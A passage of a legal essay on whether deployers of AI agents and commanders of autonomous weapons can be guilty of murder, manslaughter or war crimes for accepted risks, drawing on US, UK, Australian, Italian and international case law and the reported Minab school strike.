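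A companion case and a later one give some idea of where courts draw the line between recklessness and depraved indifference. In *People v Swinton*, decided with *Feingold*, the New York Court of Appeals found enough evidence that the parents of a severely malnourished baby were reckless, but not that they were depravedly indifferent. In *People v Heidgen*, by contrast, Chief Judge Lippman (2013) upheld the murder convictions of three intoxicated drivers whose outrageous driving had killed people.

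### *Knoller* and the record of warnings

In California, a murder charge against a deployer would rest on implied malice. The closest thing to a precedent for a deployer who ignored many warnings is *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California Supreme Court case about a fatal dog attack. The opinion describes in detail the warnings the defendant ignored.

In 2000 Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, both lawyers, took over several Presa Canario dogs from Janet Coumbs on behalf of two prison inmates who wanted to breed them. Coumbs told Knoller that the dogs had killed her sheep, and at the handover she said that two of them, Hera and Fury, should be shot. A veterinarian who had vaccinated the dogs wrote to Knoller that they had no training or discipline and would be a liability in any household. He also mentioned a boy who had recently lost an arm to large dogs, and Knoller thanked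 him for the information.

The couple then moved Hera, who weighed 130 pounds, and a 150-pound male named Bane into their sixth-floor apartment in San Francisco. Knoller admitted in a letter that she lacked the strength to handle Bane. A neighbour and a dog walker each suggested a muzzle, and a trainer recommended training and a choke collar. The couple followed none of this advice. About thirty incidents followed, including a bite to one neighbour, a lunge at the stomach of another who was eight months pregnant, and a charge at a postman who feared for his life. Bane injured Noel's finger so badly that he needed surgery. In December one of the dogs bit Diane Whipple, who lived across the lobby.

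On 26 January 2001 Knoller took Bane up to the roof on a leash, without a muzzle. On the way back the dog dragged Knoller across the lobby to Whipple, whom he killed. Knoller testified that she'd had no idea he could do such a thing, and asked how anyone could have anticipated it. The trial judge disbelieved most of her evidence but believed her on this point. He thought she knew the dogs would badly hurt somebody one day, but not that they were likely to kill, so he ordered the new trial on the murder count.

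The California Supreme Court held that he had mixed up the objective and subjective halves of implied malice. Objectively, the act must involve a high probability of death, but subjectively the defendant need only know that it endangers life, not how probable death is. The court sent the case back, and in 2008 a different trial judge reinstated the murder conviction. Knoller's sentence, which had been four years, became fifteen years to life. In *Marjorie Knoller v. Walter Miller* (2016), the Ninth Circuit rejected her federal challenge.

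These facts translate easily into a deployment record. Coumbs and the veterinarian would be outside testers, the thirty incidents would be an incident log, and the muzzle would be an inexpensive safeguard that several people had recommended. Knoller's letter would be an internal email admitting that the company could not control its agent. None of the earlier incidents had killed a person, so a deployer could not safely assume that near misses don't count. The prosecution's expert on dogs testified that good behaviour on some occasions does not rule out violence on others, which is a partial answer to a company that points to millions of correct orders. Just Security makes a similar point about technology makers, that criminal liability may follow when decision makers know of specific dangers and fail to take reasonable steps.

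The comparison is weaker on the question of whose act caused the death. The trial judge considered Noel more culpable than Knoller, because he knew that she couldn't control Bane and left her to walk the dog. Yet prosecutors charged Noel only with involuntary manslaughter and a dog-owner's offence. The California Supreme Court saw nothing improper in that, since the immediate cause of the death was Knoller's own decision to walk an unmuzzled dog through the building. An executive who approves a launch and goes home looks more like Noel. But no one is handling an autonomous agent when it acts, so the decision to launch it may be the last human decision before the death.

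A more recent ruling on the objective half is a bigger obstacle. Andres Reyes was fifteen when he cycled with other gang members, one of them armed, to the edge of a rival gang's territory, where one of the group shot and killed a driver. In *People v. Reyes*, Justice Liu (2023) held that the ride itself did not carry the high degree of probability of death that implied malice requires. Death must be more than a remote or mere possibility. He also found that Reyes had not caused the death, because creating a dangerous situation that may or may not turn fatal is not enough.

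Californian courts have since found the probability requirement satisfied in quite different settings. The California Court of Appeal did so in a fatal driving case, *People v. Pierce* (2025). Ettinger (2025) reports in *Wednesday’s conference recap* that another appellate panel upheld a murder conviction for supplying pills that contained a fatal dose of fentanyl, and that the California Supreme Court declined to review it over two dissents. The panel's opinion is unpublished, so it has little value as precedent. No reported decision has applied the test to a product with a very low failure rate.

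A deployer's failure to switch off a running agent would be harder to prosecute as murder than the launch. In *People v. Collins*, Justice Evans (2025) considered a mother who failed to protect her two-month-old son from another person's fatal act. According to At the Lectern's *Divided Supreme Court overturns mother’s conviction for her infant’s murder* (2025), the majority called it a close case but found the evidence insufficient for murder. But a company has more control over its software than that mother had over a violent man, and a prosecutor would probably describe each day of continued operation as a new act.

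### Murder convictions at Film Recovery Systems

A court has convicted company managers of murder for a death none of them wanted. Film Recovery Systems, near Chicago, extracted silver from used X-ray film by soaking it in open vats of sodium cyanide solution. Nobody told the workers they were handling cyanide. They had poor ventilation and no proper protective clothing, and they suffered headaches, dizziness and vomiting. On 10 February 1983 Stefan Golab became faint while stirring a tank, collapsed and died of cyanide poisoning.

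After hearing 59 witnesses, a judge convicted three men who ran the plant, Steven O'Neil, Charles Kirschbaum and Daniel Rodriguez, of murder. Each received 25 years in prison. Murder required more than recklessness, because Illinois prosecutors had to prove that the men knew their acts created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm. The judge also convicted the men of reckless conduct towards fourteen other workers, and convicted Film Recovery and a sister company of involuntary manslaughter.

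Those extra convictions led the appellate court to reverse all the convictions in 1990 and order a retrial, though it did not consider the evidence too weak to support them. In Illinois, knowledge and recklessness are mutually exclusive, so a court can't find that a defendant had both on the same evidence. The appellate court saw no difference between what the men knew about Golab and what they knew about the others. The companies also could not have killed Golab recklessly through the same men who had killed him knowingly. The three men pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter in 1993.

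The Illinois State Bar Association's *People v. Hale* (2025) shows that the Illinois rule still applies. An appellate court reversed two murder convictions because the trial judge had told the jury it could also find reckless homicide. The Model Penal Code would avoid this problem because proof of knowledge also satisfies its requirement of recklessness. The reversal therefore resulted from how Illinois combines charges and does not protect executives in general. Film Recovery is still a much easier case than most AI deployments would be, since the men ran a plant where the air made people sick and the danger was present on every shift.

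### England, Scotland and Australia

English law requires much more for murder. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter because the trial judge had let the jury convict if he realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. When the defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, the jury may find the intent for murder only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he knew it. An executive who takes even a grave risk without aiming to cause such harm is therefore not guilty of murder in England unless that test is met.

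English recklessness, however, is wider than the American version in one respect, because the risk doesn't have to be substantial. A person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances he knows of. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, causing about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they had not realised that the fire might spread. But *R v G* was about damage to property, and English judges have sometimes demanded more for reckless manslaughter, including awareness that serious injury was highly probable. Prosecutors seldom test the point because gross negligence manslaughter does not require them to prove awareness.

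In Scotland, a person who kills with "wicked recklessness" commits murder even if he did not intend to kill. But in *HM Advocate v Purcell* (2007), which concerned a driver who killed a child at a pedestrian crossing, the High Court held that wicked recklessness requires an act intended to cause physical injury. A deployer normally intends no injury, so the more likely charge is culpable homicide.

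The leading Australian case is *R v Crabbe* (1985). After staff threw him out of a motel bar near Uluru, Douglas Crabbe drove a truck through its wall and killed five people. The High Court held that recklessness is enough for murder only if the defendant knows that death or grievous bodily harm is probable, not just possible. In New South Wales, whose statute refers to reckless indifference to human life, he must foresee that death itself is probable. This is stricter than the subjective half of the Californian test, which Knoller could satisfy without knowing that death was likely.

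### The hospital agent under the common-law tests

Under the Model Penal Code, the chief executive's awareness of the risk would be fairly easy to prove, unless there was evidence that he or she honestly disbelieved the company's estimate. Whether the risk was justified depends on how much it would cost to have pharmacists check the orders. Checking 2 million orders a year at one minute each would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time pharmacists. At $150,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year and prevent at most two deaths, so about $1.5 million per life. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at around $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth the money. By that standard, the refusal looks hard to justify. If each check took fifteen minutes, however, the cost would exceed $22 million per life, and the chief executive would have a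 respectable defence.

A jury does not have to use a transport economist's cost-benefit analysis, but it would still have to find that the risk was substantial and that refusing the safeguard was a gross deviation from the expected standard of conduct. If it found both, the conviction would be for manslaughter. Extreme indifference would be difficult to prove against someone who had considered a safeguard and thought it too expensive, although the prosecution would have a better chance if the safeguard was cheap and the refusal contemptuous.

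New York prosecutors could also seek a manslaughter conviction, since the state's definition of recklessness is close to the Code's. For murder, they would need to prove that the chief executive did not care and that there was a grave risk of death, which the New York State Unified Court System's jury instructions define as a "grave and unjustifiable" risk that another person will die. A message saying that the company could live with two deaths a year would help prove the indifference but not the gravity of the risk. If the chief executive knowingly left the agent running while it gave fatal doses to one newborn in twenty, prosecutors might be able to prove both.

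In California, the chief executive who read the estimate probably knew that the agent endangered lives, which is enough for the mental element of murder under *Knoller*. The murder charge would more likely fail on the act element, because after *Reyes* a one-in-a-million chance of death per order looks too remote, unless the court accepts the whole year's operation as the relevant act. Prosecutors could still charge involuntary manslaughter. The defence would be much weaker in the neonatal version of the case, though it is unclear whether a one-in-twenty chance is a "high degree of probability".

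An English court would rule out murder on the original facts, because even an 86% chance of at least one death in a year is not a virtual certainty. It could find the chief executive reckless in the *R v G* sense if it was reasonable to pay for one minute of a pharmacist's time per order. But if the judge also required awareness that serious injury was highly probable, the prosecution would face the same argument about whether to assess the risk over one order or 2 million, and would probably prefer to charge gross negligence manslaughter.

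## Whether accepting a risk is enough for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons

Unlike a hospital's AI agent, an autonomous weapon is meant to kill, and killing enemy fighters in an armed conflict is normally lawful. A commander may also attack knowing that civilians nearby will die, provided the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. But he may not target civilians or fire without distinguishing them from fighters. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one, so it may hit civilians by mistake. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Marta Bo (2022) gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to hit tanks but instead hits a bus full of civilians.

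The commander in such a case wanted to destroy tanks and knew, at most, that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has held that accepting a risk is generally not enough for a conviction, but the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough for attacks on civilians. Neither court was dealing with AI. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo reported that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so applying these rulings to such weapons means reasoning by analogy.

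### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

Under Article 30, the ICC's default rule on mental states, the defendant must have acted with both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. The article applies this requirement separately to conduct, consequences and circumstances. A person intends conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

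Suppose a commander launches an autonomous drone that kills a teacher, and he is charged with a crime that requires a death. The conduct is easy to prove because he meant to launch the drone. But since he did not intend the teacher's death, the prosecutor must show he was aware that such a death would occur in the ordinary course of events, and the case depends on how certain of this he had to be.

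The ICC's judges first set this requirement low. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber held, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, who used child soldiers, that Article 30 covers a suspect who knows that a crime may result and reconciles himself to it. This test is close to the German one for conditional intent. Two years later another chamber rejected this reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic.

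In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the chamber relied mainly on the wording of Article 30. The drafters wrote that a consequence "will occur", and could have written "may occur" if a possibility was enough. The judges therefore required "virtual certainty", meaning that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it. They also cited the rule that a court must read definitions of crimes strictly, and did not think it was their job to widen Article 30 to cover more people.

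The drafting history gave the judges further support. A 1996 draft included a note that recklessness and conditional intent needed further consideration. Later drafts omitted conditional intent, and a working group at the final conference in Rome deleted the paragraph on recklessness. The deletion is weaker evidence than the judges suggested, because the paragraph defined recklessness only for crimes whose own definitions mentioned it. But that limit also supports the judges' reading, since it means the drafters saw recklessness as an exception to the general rule.

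Later chambers followed the Bemba decision. The 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, required that the defendant could hardly imagine the consequence not occurring. That December, the ICC's Appeals Chamber confirmed in Lubanga's case that "will occur" means virtual certainty. Some scholars still disagree. Mohamed Badar quotes the criminal lawyer Kai Ambos, who thinks that some versions of conditional intent might fit Article 30. But those versions require awareness or certainty of the consequence, so they would be of little use against a commander who knew only of a modest risk.

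The words "unless otherwise provided" allow exceptions to the default rule, but not for the most obvious charge, attacking civilians. The Rome Statute defines this crime as "intentionally directing attacks" against them, and Bo cites a 2008 ICC decision that requires direct intent. In her 2022 article, she treats either direct intent or practical certainty as sufficient. On either view, a commander who merely accepted the risk of hitting the bus would not be guilty.

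### Why the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo while its soldiers shelled the city and sniped at residents. The tribunal convicted him in 2003, and its Appeals Chamber upheld the conviction in 2006. The prosecution relied on a crime in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and forbids "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack.

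According to Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, the judges interpreted "wilfully" by following the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, which includes recklessness but excludes ordinary negligence. The commentary describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Although "recklessness" is a common-law term, this definition describes conditional intent, because the person must accept the possible result as well as be aware of it. The tribunal was free to adopt this definition because its statute contained no equivalent of Article 30.

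It also treated indiscriminate attacks as a form of attack on civilians. This matters for autonomous weapons because a machine that confuses buses with tanks is more likely to lead to an indiscriminate attack than to a deliberate one. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute defines a separate war crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between civilian and military targets. The ICC has since also applied the crime of attacking civilians to indiscriminate attacks. Bo points out that the crime fits these attacks awkwardly, because someone who attacks indiscriminately usually takes a risk with civilians rather than aiming at them.

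*Galić* is a weaker precedent for AI than its wording suggests. The tribunal also found that the campaign was meant to terrorise civilians, so the outcome did not depend on accepted risk alone. A commander who wants his weapon to hit only tanks is a much harder case.

### Bo's argument for accepted risk

Bo wants the ICC to move towards the Yugoslavia tribunal's position. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), she argues that the crime of attacking civilians should cover a person who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. If hitting civilians is one of several possible outcomes, hardly anyone will be virtually certain of it in advance, so the person who took the risk escapes liability under the present standard.

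Yet she expects that most cases where people and machines select targets together would not meet even this lower standard, because working with the machine changes what its users notice and understand. Her 2025 article quotes a report by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as targets for the Israeli army. One source said that personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. An officer working at this speed may never form a belief about the danger to a particular family. The commander who introduced the 20-second routine had more time to think, and the case against him would be stronger if he had also seen the system's error rates.

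Many people will supervise a weapon that someone else launched, so their offence would be failing to stop it. Most national legal systems treat such a failure as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to intervene, and Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no general clause of this kind because the negotiators deleted it, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. The supervisor must also have been able to intervene, which may be impossible if the weapon acts within seconds.

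Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, objects that a lack of accountability for autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is greater than the existing lack of accountability for human soldiers. He expects the weapons to make fewer mistakes. Soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes, and the law does not punish them. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and it killed dozens of civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the case because they accepted that he had believed only insurgents were there.

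Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that a proper comparison requires good statistics on human errors. She also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate, since people choose the training data and the machine then influences their decisions. Heller's point is still a defence for a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon. It is a much weaker defence for one who knew that the weapon had repeatedly confused civilians with fighters, because he was not honestly mistaken about its reliability.

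### Weapons that learn from data

Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, considers soldiers who actually want to commit a war crime using weapons that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. After enough learning, the weapons' behaviour may no longer depend much on what their designers put in. An operator can still predict such a weapon fairly well in a closed environment like a chessboard, but a battlefield keeps producing situations that were not in the training data. It may also be impossible to find out afterwards why the weapon acted as it did.

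In her first scenario, a soldier activates a weapon of this kind to kill a wounded enemy, who is no longer a lawful target, and the enemy dies. Most national courts would convict, because a person who wants a death does not have to be sure of achieving it. Most scholars read Article 30 the same way. A minority read its phrase "intent and knowledge" as requiring near-certainty even from someone who wanted the result. On that reading, the soldier could escape conviction because the weapon was too unpredictable for him to be nearly certain it would kill.

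In the second scenario, the weapon kills a different wounded soldier on the same battlefield. English and Italian law would transfer the intent to the actual victim. German courts would convict the defendant of attempted killing of the intended victim and negligent killing of the other. The Rome Statute has no rule on this, and Greipl thinks the German solution fits the Statute's strict approach better. But the ICC does not punish negligence, so the actual death would go unpunished.

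Greipl suggests that recognising conditional intent would make it harder for users to escape liability by citing a weapon's unpredictability, and would push armies and developers to set standards for its use. Unpredictability makes it harder to prove that a commander was certain of a result, but easier to prove that he knew something might go wrong. Even so, conditional intent would cover the second scenario only if the soldier realised that the weapon might hit somebody else and accepted that risk.

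### Coco's general and the school

Coco's scenario is closer to the ordinary deployer's position. A general knows that an autonomous weapon has misidentified civilians as fighters in earlier incidents. Under pressure to achieve results, he dismisses concerns about these errors and lets the weapon operate independently in a city. It mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

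Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, since he foresaw the error and had reason to be cautious. However, the word "dismisses" leaves room for a defence. If the general thought using the weapon was worth the civilian deaths, he accepted them. If he believed engineers who told him that an update had fixed the problem, he was at most negligent.

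Under Article 30 he would probably go free in either case. Suppose the weapon had misidentified one target in twenty. A general who ordered a single strike would be far from virtually certain that it would hit civilians. Over a hundred independent strikes, the chance of at least one error would be more than 99%, but a prosecutor would have to persuade the court to consider the whole campaign instead of the attack on the school. A further problem for the charge of intentionally directing an attack against civilians is that the general wanted to hit fighters every time.

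Coco then changes the case so that a data analyst conceals the weapon's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards, and the general authorises the strike. If the three acted together on a plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime, they could all be guilty as joint perpetrators. Liability is much easier to establish here than in the original case, where the general only ignored a warning, because the analyst and the engineer acted deliberately.

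Some scholars would use the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise to avoid the problem. In its widest form, the doctrine covers crimes that were a foreseeable result of a shared criminal plan. Coco is not persuaded, because the plan itself must be criminal, which an ordinary military operation is not, and somebody must still commit the additional crime. The ICC's judges have also declined to use the doctrine.

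### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commanders knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence and much easier to prove than virtual certainty. In Bemba's case, the pre-trial chamber refused to send him to trial as a joint perpetrator but did so as a commander. The trial court convicted him in 2016, and the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018.

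A prosecutor of Coco's general would have difficulty treating the weapon as his subordinate, because a subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine legally cannot do. Coco also agrees with Alessandra Spadaro, another international lawyer, that controlling a weapon is different from commanding people. A commander can court-martial a soldier who shoots at a school, but the duty to punish makes no sense for a drone. Effective control is also doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it.

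Superior responsibility still works where people under the general's command misuse the weapon. If operators deliberately switched off its civilian filter and he knew, he could be responsible for their crime. But if they honestly trusted the weapon, they committed no crime for which he could be responsible. Some commentators would treat superior responsibility as a separate offence of failing in one's duty. That might remove the need for a guilty subordinate, but Coco thinks it would require significant legal development.

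### The proposed offence of negligent deployment

Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new crime called Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems. It would apply to people and organisations that design, deploy or control fully autonomous weapons, if their negligence causes unlawful harm or creates a substantial risk of it. Negligently creating such a risk would be an endangerment offence even if nobody was hurt. Vuletić wants countries to adopt this crime, or a similar one, in harmonised national laws.

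Under this offence, a prosecutor would only have to prove that a careful general would have kept the weapon out of the city until engineers had found the cause of the earlier errors, not what Coco's general privately accepted. The offence could also cover a manufacturer that tested the weapon only in open desert and sold it for use in towns.

One objection is that the states that negotiated the Rome Statute deliberately kept the threshold for war crimes high, so that a conviction would mark someone as more than careless. A national offence with its own name and lower penalties would partly meet this concern. Heller's comparison raises a different problem. A soldier who carelessly misidentified a bus himself might commit no war crime, while one who carelessly relied on a machine would be guilty of the new offence. This difference may be defensible, because a commander can test a weapon before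 a battle and one faulty design can cause the same error in hundreds of places.

Bo's work also suggests that, under a negligence offence, blame could fall on the lowest-ranking operator, who is easy to identify and may have had only seconds to react. After accidents with automated aircraft, investigators and the public have often blamed the pilot even though the automation had taken over much of the flying. Vuletić's inclusion of designers and manufacturers reduces this danger in principle, but the armed forces that use these weapons would hold most of the evidence, much of it secret, and their own governments would have to prosecute.

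Coco is open to lowering the threshold to negligence, and also discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to go further and impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Strict liability is hard to reconcile with the reason for asking about mental states at all.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relies on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

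The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven's role in the campaign is much clearer than its role in the attack on the school. Maven also supports human decisions, so Minab is not a case of a weapon choosing its own target.

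Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline attributes the strike to AI alone, which goes further than these officials did. Press reports also mention ignored warnings. Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

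The Pentagon has not published the findings that would settle these points. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, says the investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By 26 November the Pentagon had still released nothing, according to Newsweek.

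Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so a trial at the ICC is unlikely. Neither has ratified Additional Protocol I, the treaty applied in *Galić*, so a prosecutor could not rely on it directly. American military law could matter more. It treats a killing as murder if the act was inherently dangerous and showed "wanton disregard of human life", and treats a killing by culpable negligence as involuntary manslaughter.

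To prove intent in the ICC's sense, a prosecutor would have to show that someone approved the strike knowing that the building was a working school, or practically certain that civilians would die there and that the attack was unlawful. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that the person realised the images might be out of date and went ahead without a good reason. The content of the ignored warnings is crucial. A warning that the database contained old entries would prove awareness of a general danger, but a warning that this building was now a school would prove far more, provided that it reached the person who approved the strike. Even for negligence, investigators would have to establish which checks were available and whether they would have revealed the school in time.

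They would also need to know whether Maven proposed the target or only processed one that analysts had put on a list years earlier. If the error was already in the list, the people who maintained it may be more to blame than those who deployed the AI. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. Even if this is true, it would not show what anyone knew when the missiles were launched. It could matter for a superior's duty to punish, but only if a subordinate had committed a crime.

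## The view that most deployers are negligent at most

A company that releases an AI agent usually hopes that nobody will die, and it usually has some basis for that hope because it has tested the agent, limited what it may do and told someone to watch for errors. If the agent kills a patient anyway, the company may have done all of this badly. Lawyers who object to calling this murder argue that doing it badly is negligence, which is a different wrong from deciding that releasing the agent is worth a patient's death.

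Supporters of this view argue partly from fairness. A conviction for an intentional killing labels the offender as someone who meant to take a life. If accepting a known danger were enough for that conviction, the label would also apply to car makers, drug companies and hospitals, which all know that some of their customers or patients will die. They also argue that a careful company writes down how its agent might kill someone, because it can't prevent a failure it hasn't considered. If that document alone proved intent, a company that never wrote one would be legally safer.

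### The fire at ThyssenKrupp

The German steel group ThyssenKrupp planned to close its plant in Turin and move the production lines elsewhere in Italy. Harald Espenhahn, who ran the Italian company, put off spending on fire protection until after the move. Small fires broke out on the lines almost every day, and the workers put them out themselves. On the night of 5 December 2007, they didn't put one out in time. It reached pipes carrying oil under high pressure, and seven workers died.

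In 2011 the trial court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years in prison. The Corte di cassazione's *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), the ruling of Italy's highest court in the case, recounts the trial court's finding that Espenhahn was an experienced and scrupulous manager who knew the technical rules describing flash fires. He also knew that the plant was deteriorating and that the entry section of this line was dangerous. The trial court concluded that he kept production going, and accepted the risk of a fatal fire, because stopping would have cost the company money.

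The appeal court disagreed in 2013, convicted him of negligent homicide and sentenced him to ten years. It weighed the money he wanted to save on equipment for a plant that would soon close against the damage a serious fire would do. Such a fire would destroy the lines, halt production, bring claims for the deaths and harm the company's reputation. These losses would exceed the saving many times over, so the court found it unthinkable that a clear-headed businessman had accepted such a fire in order to save the money. It thought everyone involved had assumed that the workers would put out the next fire as they had put out the others.

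The prosecution took the case to the Joint Chambers of the Corte di cassazione, the enlarged panel that settles disputed points of law. It argued that Espenhahn had conditional intent because he had accepted the risk. The Joint Chambers called "acceptance of the risk" one of the most abused expressions in the field. In the court's view, a person who knows he is in a dangerous situation and manages it badly is negligent. To act with conditional intent, he must clearly picture the specific harm, weigh it against his goal and decide to go ahead even if that harm results. An unresolved doubt about whether the harm will happen is some evidence of conditional intent but does not establish it. The court reasoned that treating accepted risk as sufficient would turn homicide from a crime of causing death into a crime of creating danger.

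The Joint Chambers thought the trial court had overlooked two facts in Espenhahn's favour. The parent group had started an all-out campaign against fires, and nothing suggested that a senior manager had knowingly defied it. The director also had the plant cleaned up before Espenhahn's visits, so Espenhahn saw it in better condition than the workers did. Neither point is very strong. The campaign was an extra warning to any manager who postponed fire equipment, and by that autumn Espenhahn had stopped visiting Turin. But the defence did not have to prove that he trusted in a good outcome, because under the ruling judges who remain in doubt must choose negligence.

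Even though the deaths were treated as negligent, Espenhahn's sentence after a further appeal hearing was nine years and eight months. The Corte di cassazione finally closed the case in 2016, according to Aimi (2017) in *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*. Espenhahn was also guilty of deliberately omitting a required safety measure, which is a separate offence in Italian law. The law therefore treated the lack of fire protection as deliberate and the seven deaths it caused as negligent.

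### The indicators, applied to an AI release

Judges can't observe what a defendant accepted, so the Corte di cassazione listed signs from which they may infer it. The list is not exhaustive, and the court warned against relying on any one sign alone. Its examples come mostly from shootings, HIV transmission and dangerous driving, so the last column below is an analogy.

| Indicator | How it counts | In an AI release |
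|---|---|---|
| The act itself | The choice of weapon, the target and repeated blows can reveal acceptance | Little help, since launching software looks the same whatever the deployer thinks |
| Distance from proper care | The more extreme the lapse, the more reason to consider intent | Whether the company skipped tests or safeguards that others in the field use |
| Personality and past experience | Experience can teach a person the danger or give him confidence | An earlier death points to intent, and years of safe use to negligence |
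| Duration and repetition | Impulsive acts suggest negligence, and long, considered conduct suggests intent | Usually favours the prosecution, because companies plan releases over weeks or months |
| Conduct afterwards | Spontaneous rescue suggests negligence | Whether the company switched the agent off or left it running |
| Purpose | Whether the harm makes sense as a price for the goal | What the company stood to gain, and what a death would cost it |
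| Probability | The less likely the harm, the more other evidence the court needs | The company's own estimate, and whether its executives believed it |
| Harm to the defendant | Danger to himself strongly suggests negligence | No physical danger, but lawsuits and perhaps the loss of a licence |
| Lawful or unlawful setting | A lawful activity makes an honest mistake more plausible | Normally favours the defence |
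| Reasons for confidence | Optimism alone counts for little, but its origin can matter | Test results and working safeguards, or just enthusiasm |
| Frank's formula | Whether he would have acted even if certain of the harm | Whether the company would have launched knowing that someone would die |

The court considered Frank's formula the most important indicator, and practically decisive where the evidence allows a reliable answer. It added that the evidence often doesn't, and that sometimes even the defendant wouldn't know the answer.

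Most of these indicators would help an ordinary deployer, which runs a lawful business, has tested the product and reacts when something goes wrong. Italian courts have found conditional intent in drivers who behaved very differently. One fled the police through a city in a stolen two-tonne van at over 100 km/h, crossing one red light after another without slowing down. A deployer would resemble him only if it left an agent running through a series of serious alarms and did nothing to reduce the danger.

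The chief executive in the invented hospital case is somewhere in between. The low estimate, the lawful setting and the absence of any earlier death point towards negligence, but his considered refusal of a written request points the other way. The comparison of goal and harm, which helped Espenhahn most, might not help him at all. A major fire would have ruined Espenhahn's plan, but two deaths a year need not ruin a hospital software company. If the company expected to settle each death for $1 million, the deaths would cost it $2 million a year, less than the $3 million for pharmacists, and a clear-headed businessman could accept them. A prosecutor would still have to show that the chief executive had reasoned this way, and without a document or a witness the doubt would favour the defence.

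### Hope without grounds

The Turin trial court accepted that Espenhahn hoped nothing would happen, but held that only a reasonable hope could rule out intent. He said he had relied on the pump room's fire system and his staff's skill. The court answered that the oil pipes ran along the whole line, well beyond the pump room, and that the staff had neither the training nor the authority to deal with the danger. The same reasoning applies to a founder who reads that an agent can kill and decides, on no evidence, that it won't. Such a founder shouldn't be better off than a colleague who acknowledged the risk, and a rule that excused blind optimism would encourage executives to be blindly optimistic.

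The appeal court replied that Espenhahn's trust was enormously imprudent, and that imprudence is negligence. This answer is better than it may seem, because a person with good reason to trust that no harm will follow is often not negligent at all. So if every unreasonable hope counted as intent, almost nobody would count as consciously negligent.

The Joint Chambers also found the trial court inconsistent. The trial court had called the other managers' hope reasonable because they relied on Espenhahn, although they had taken part in the same decisions and two of them had seen the state of the plant for themselves.

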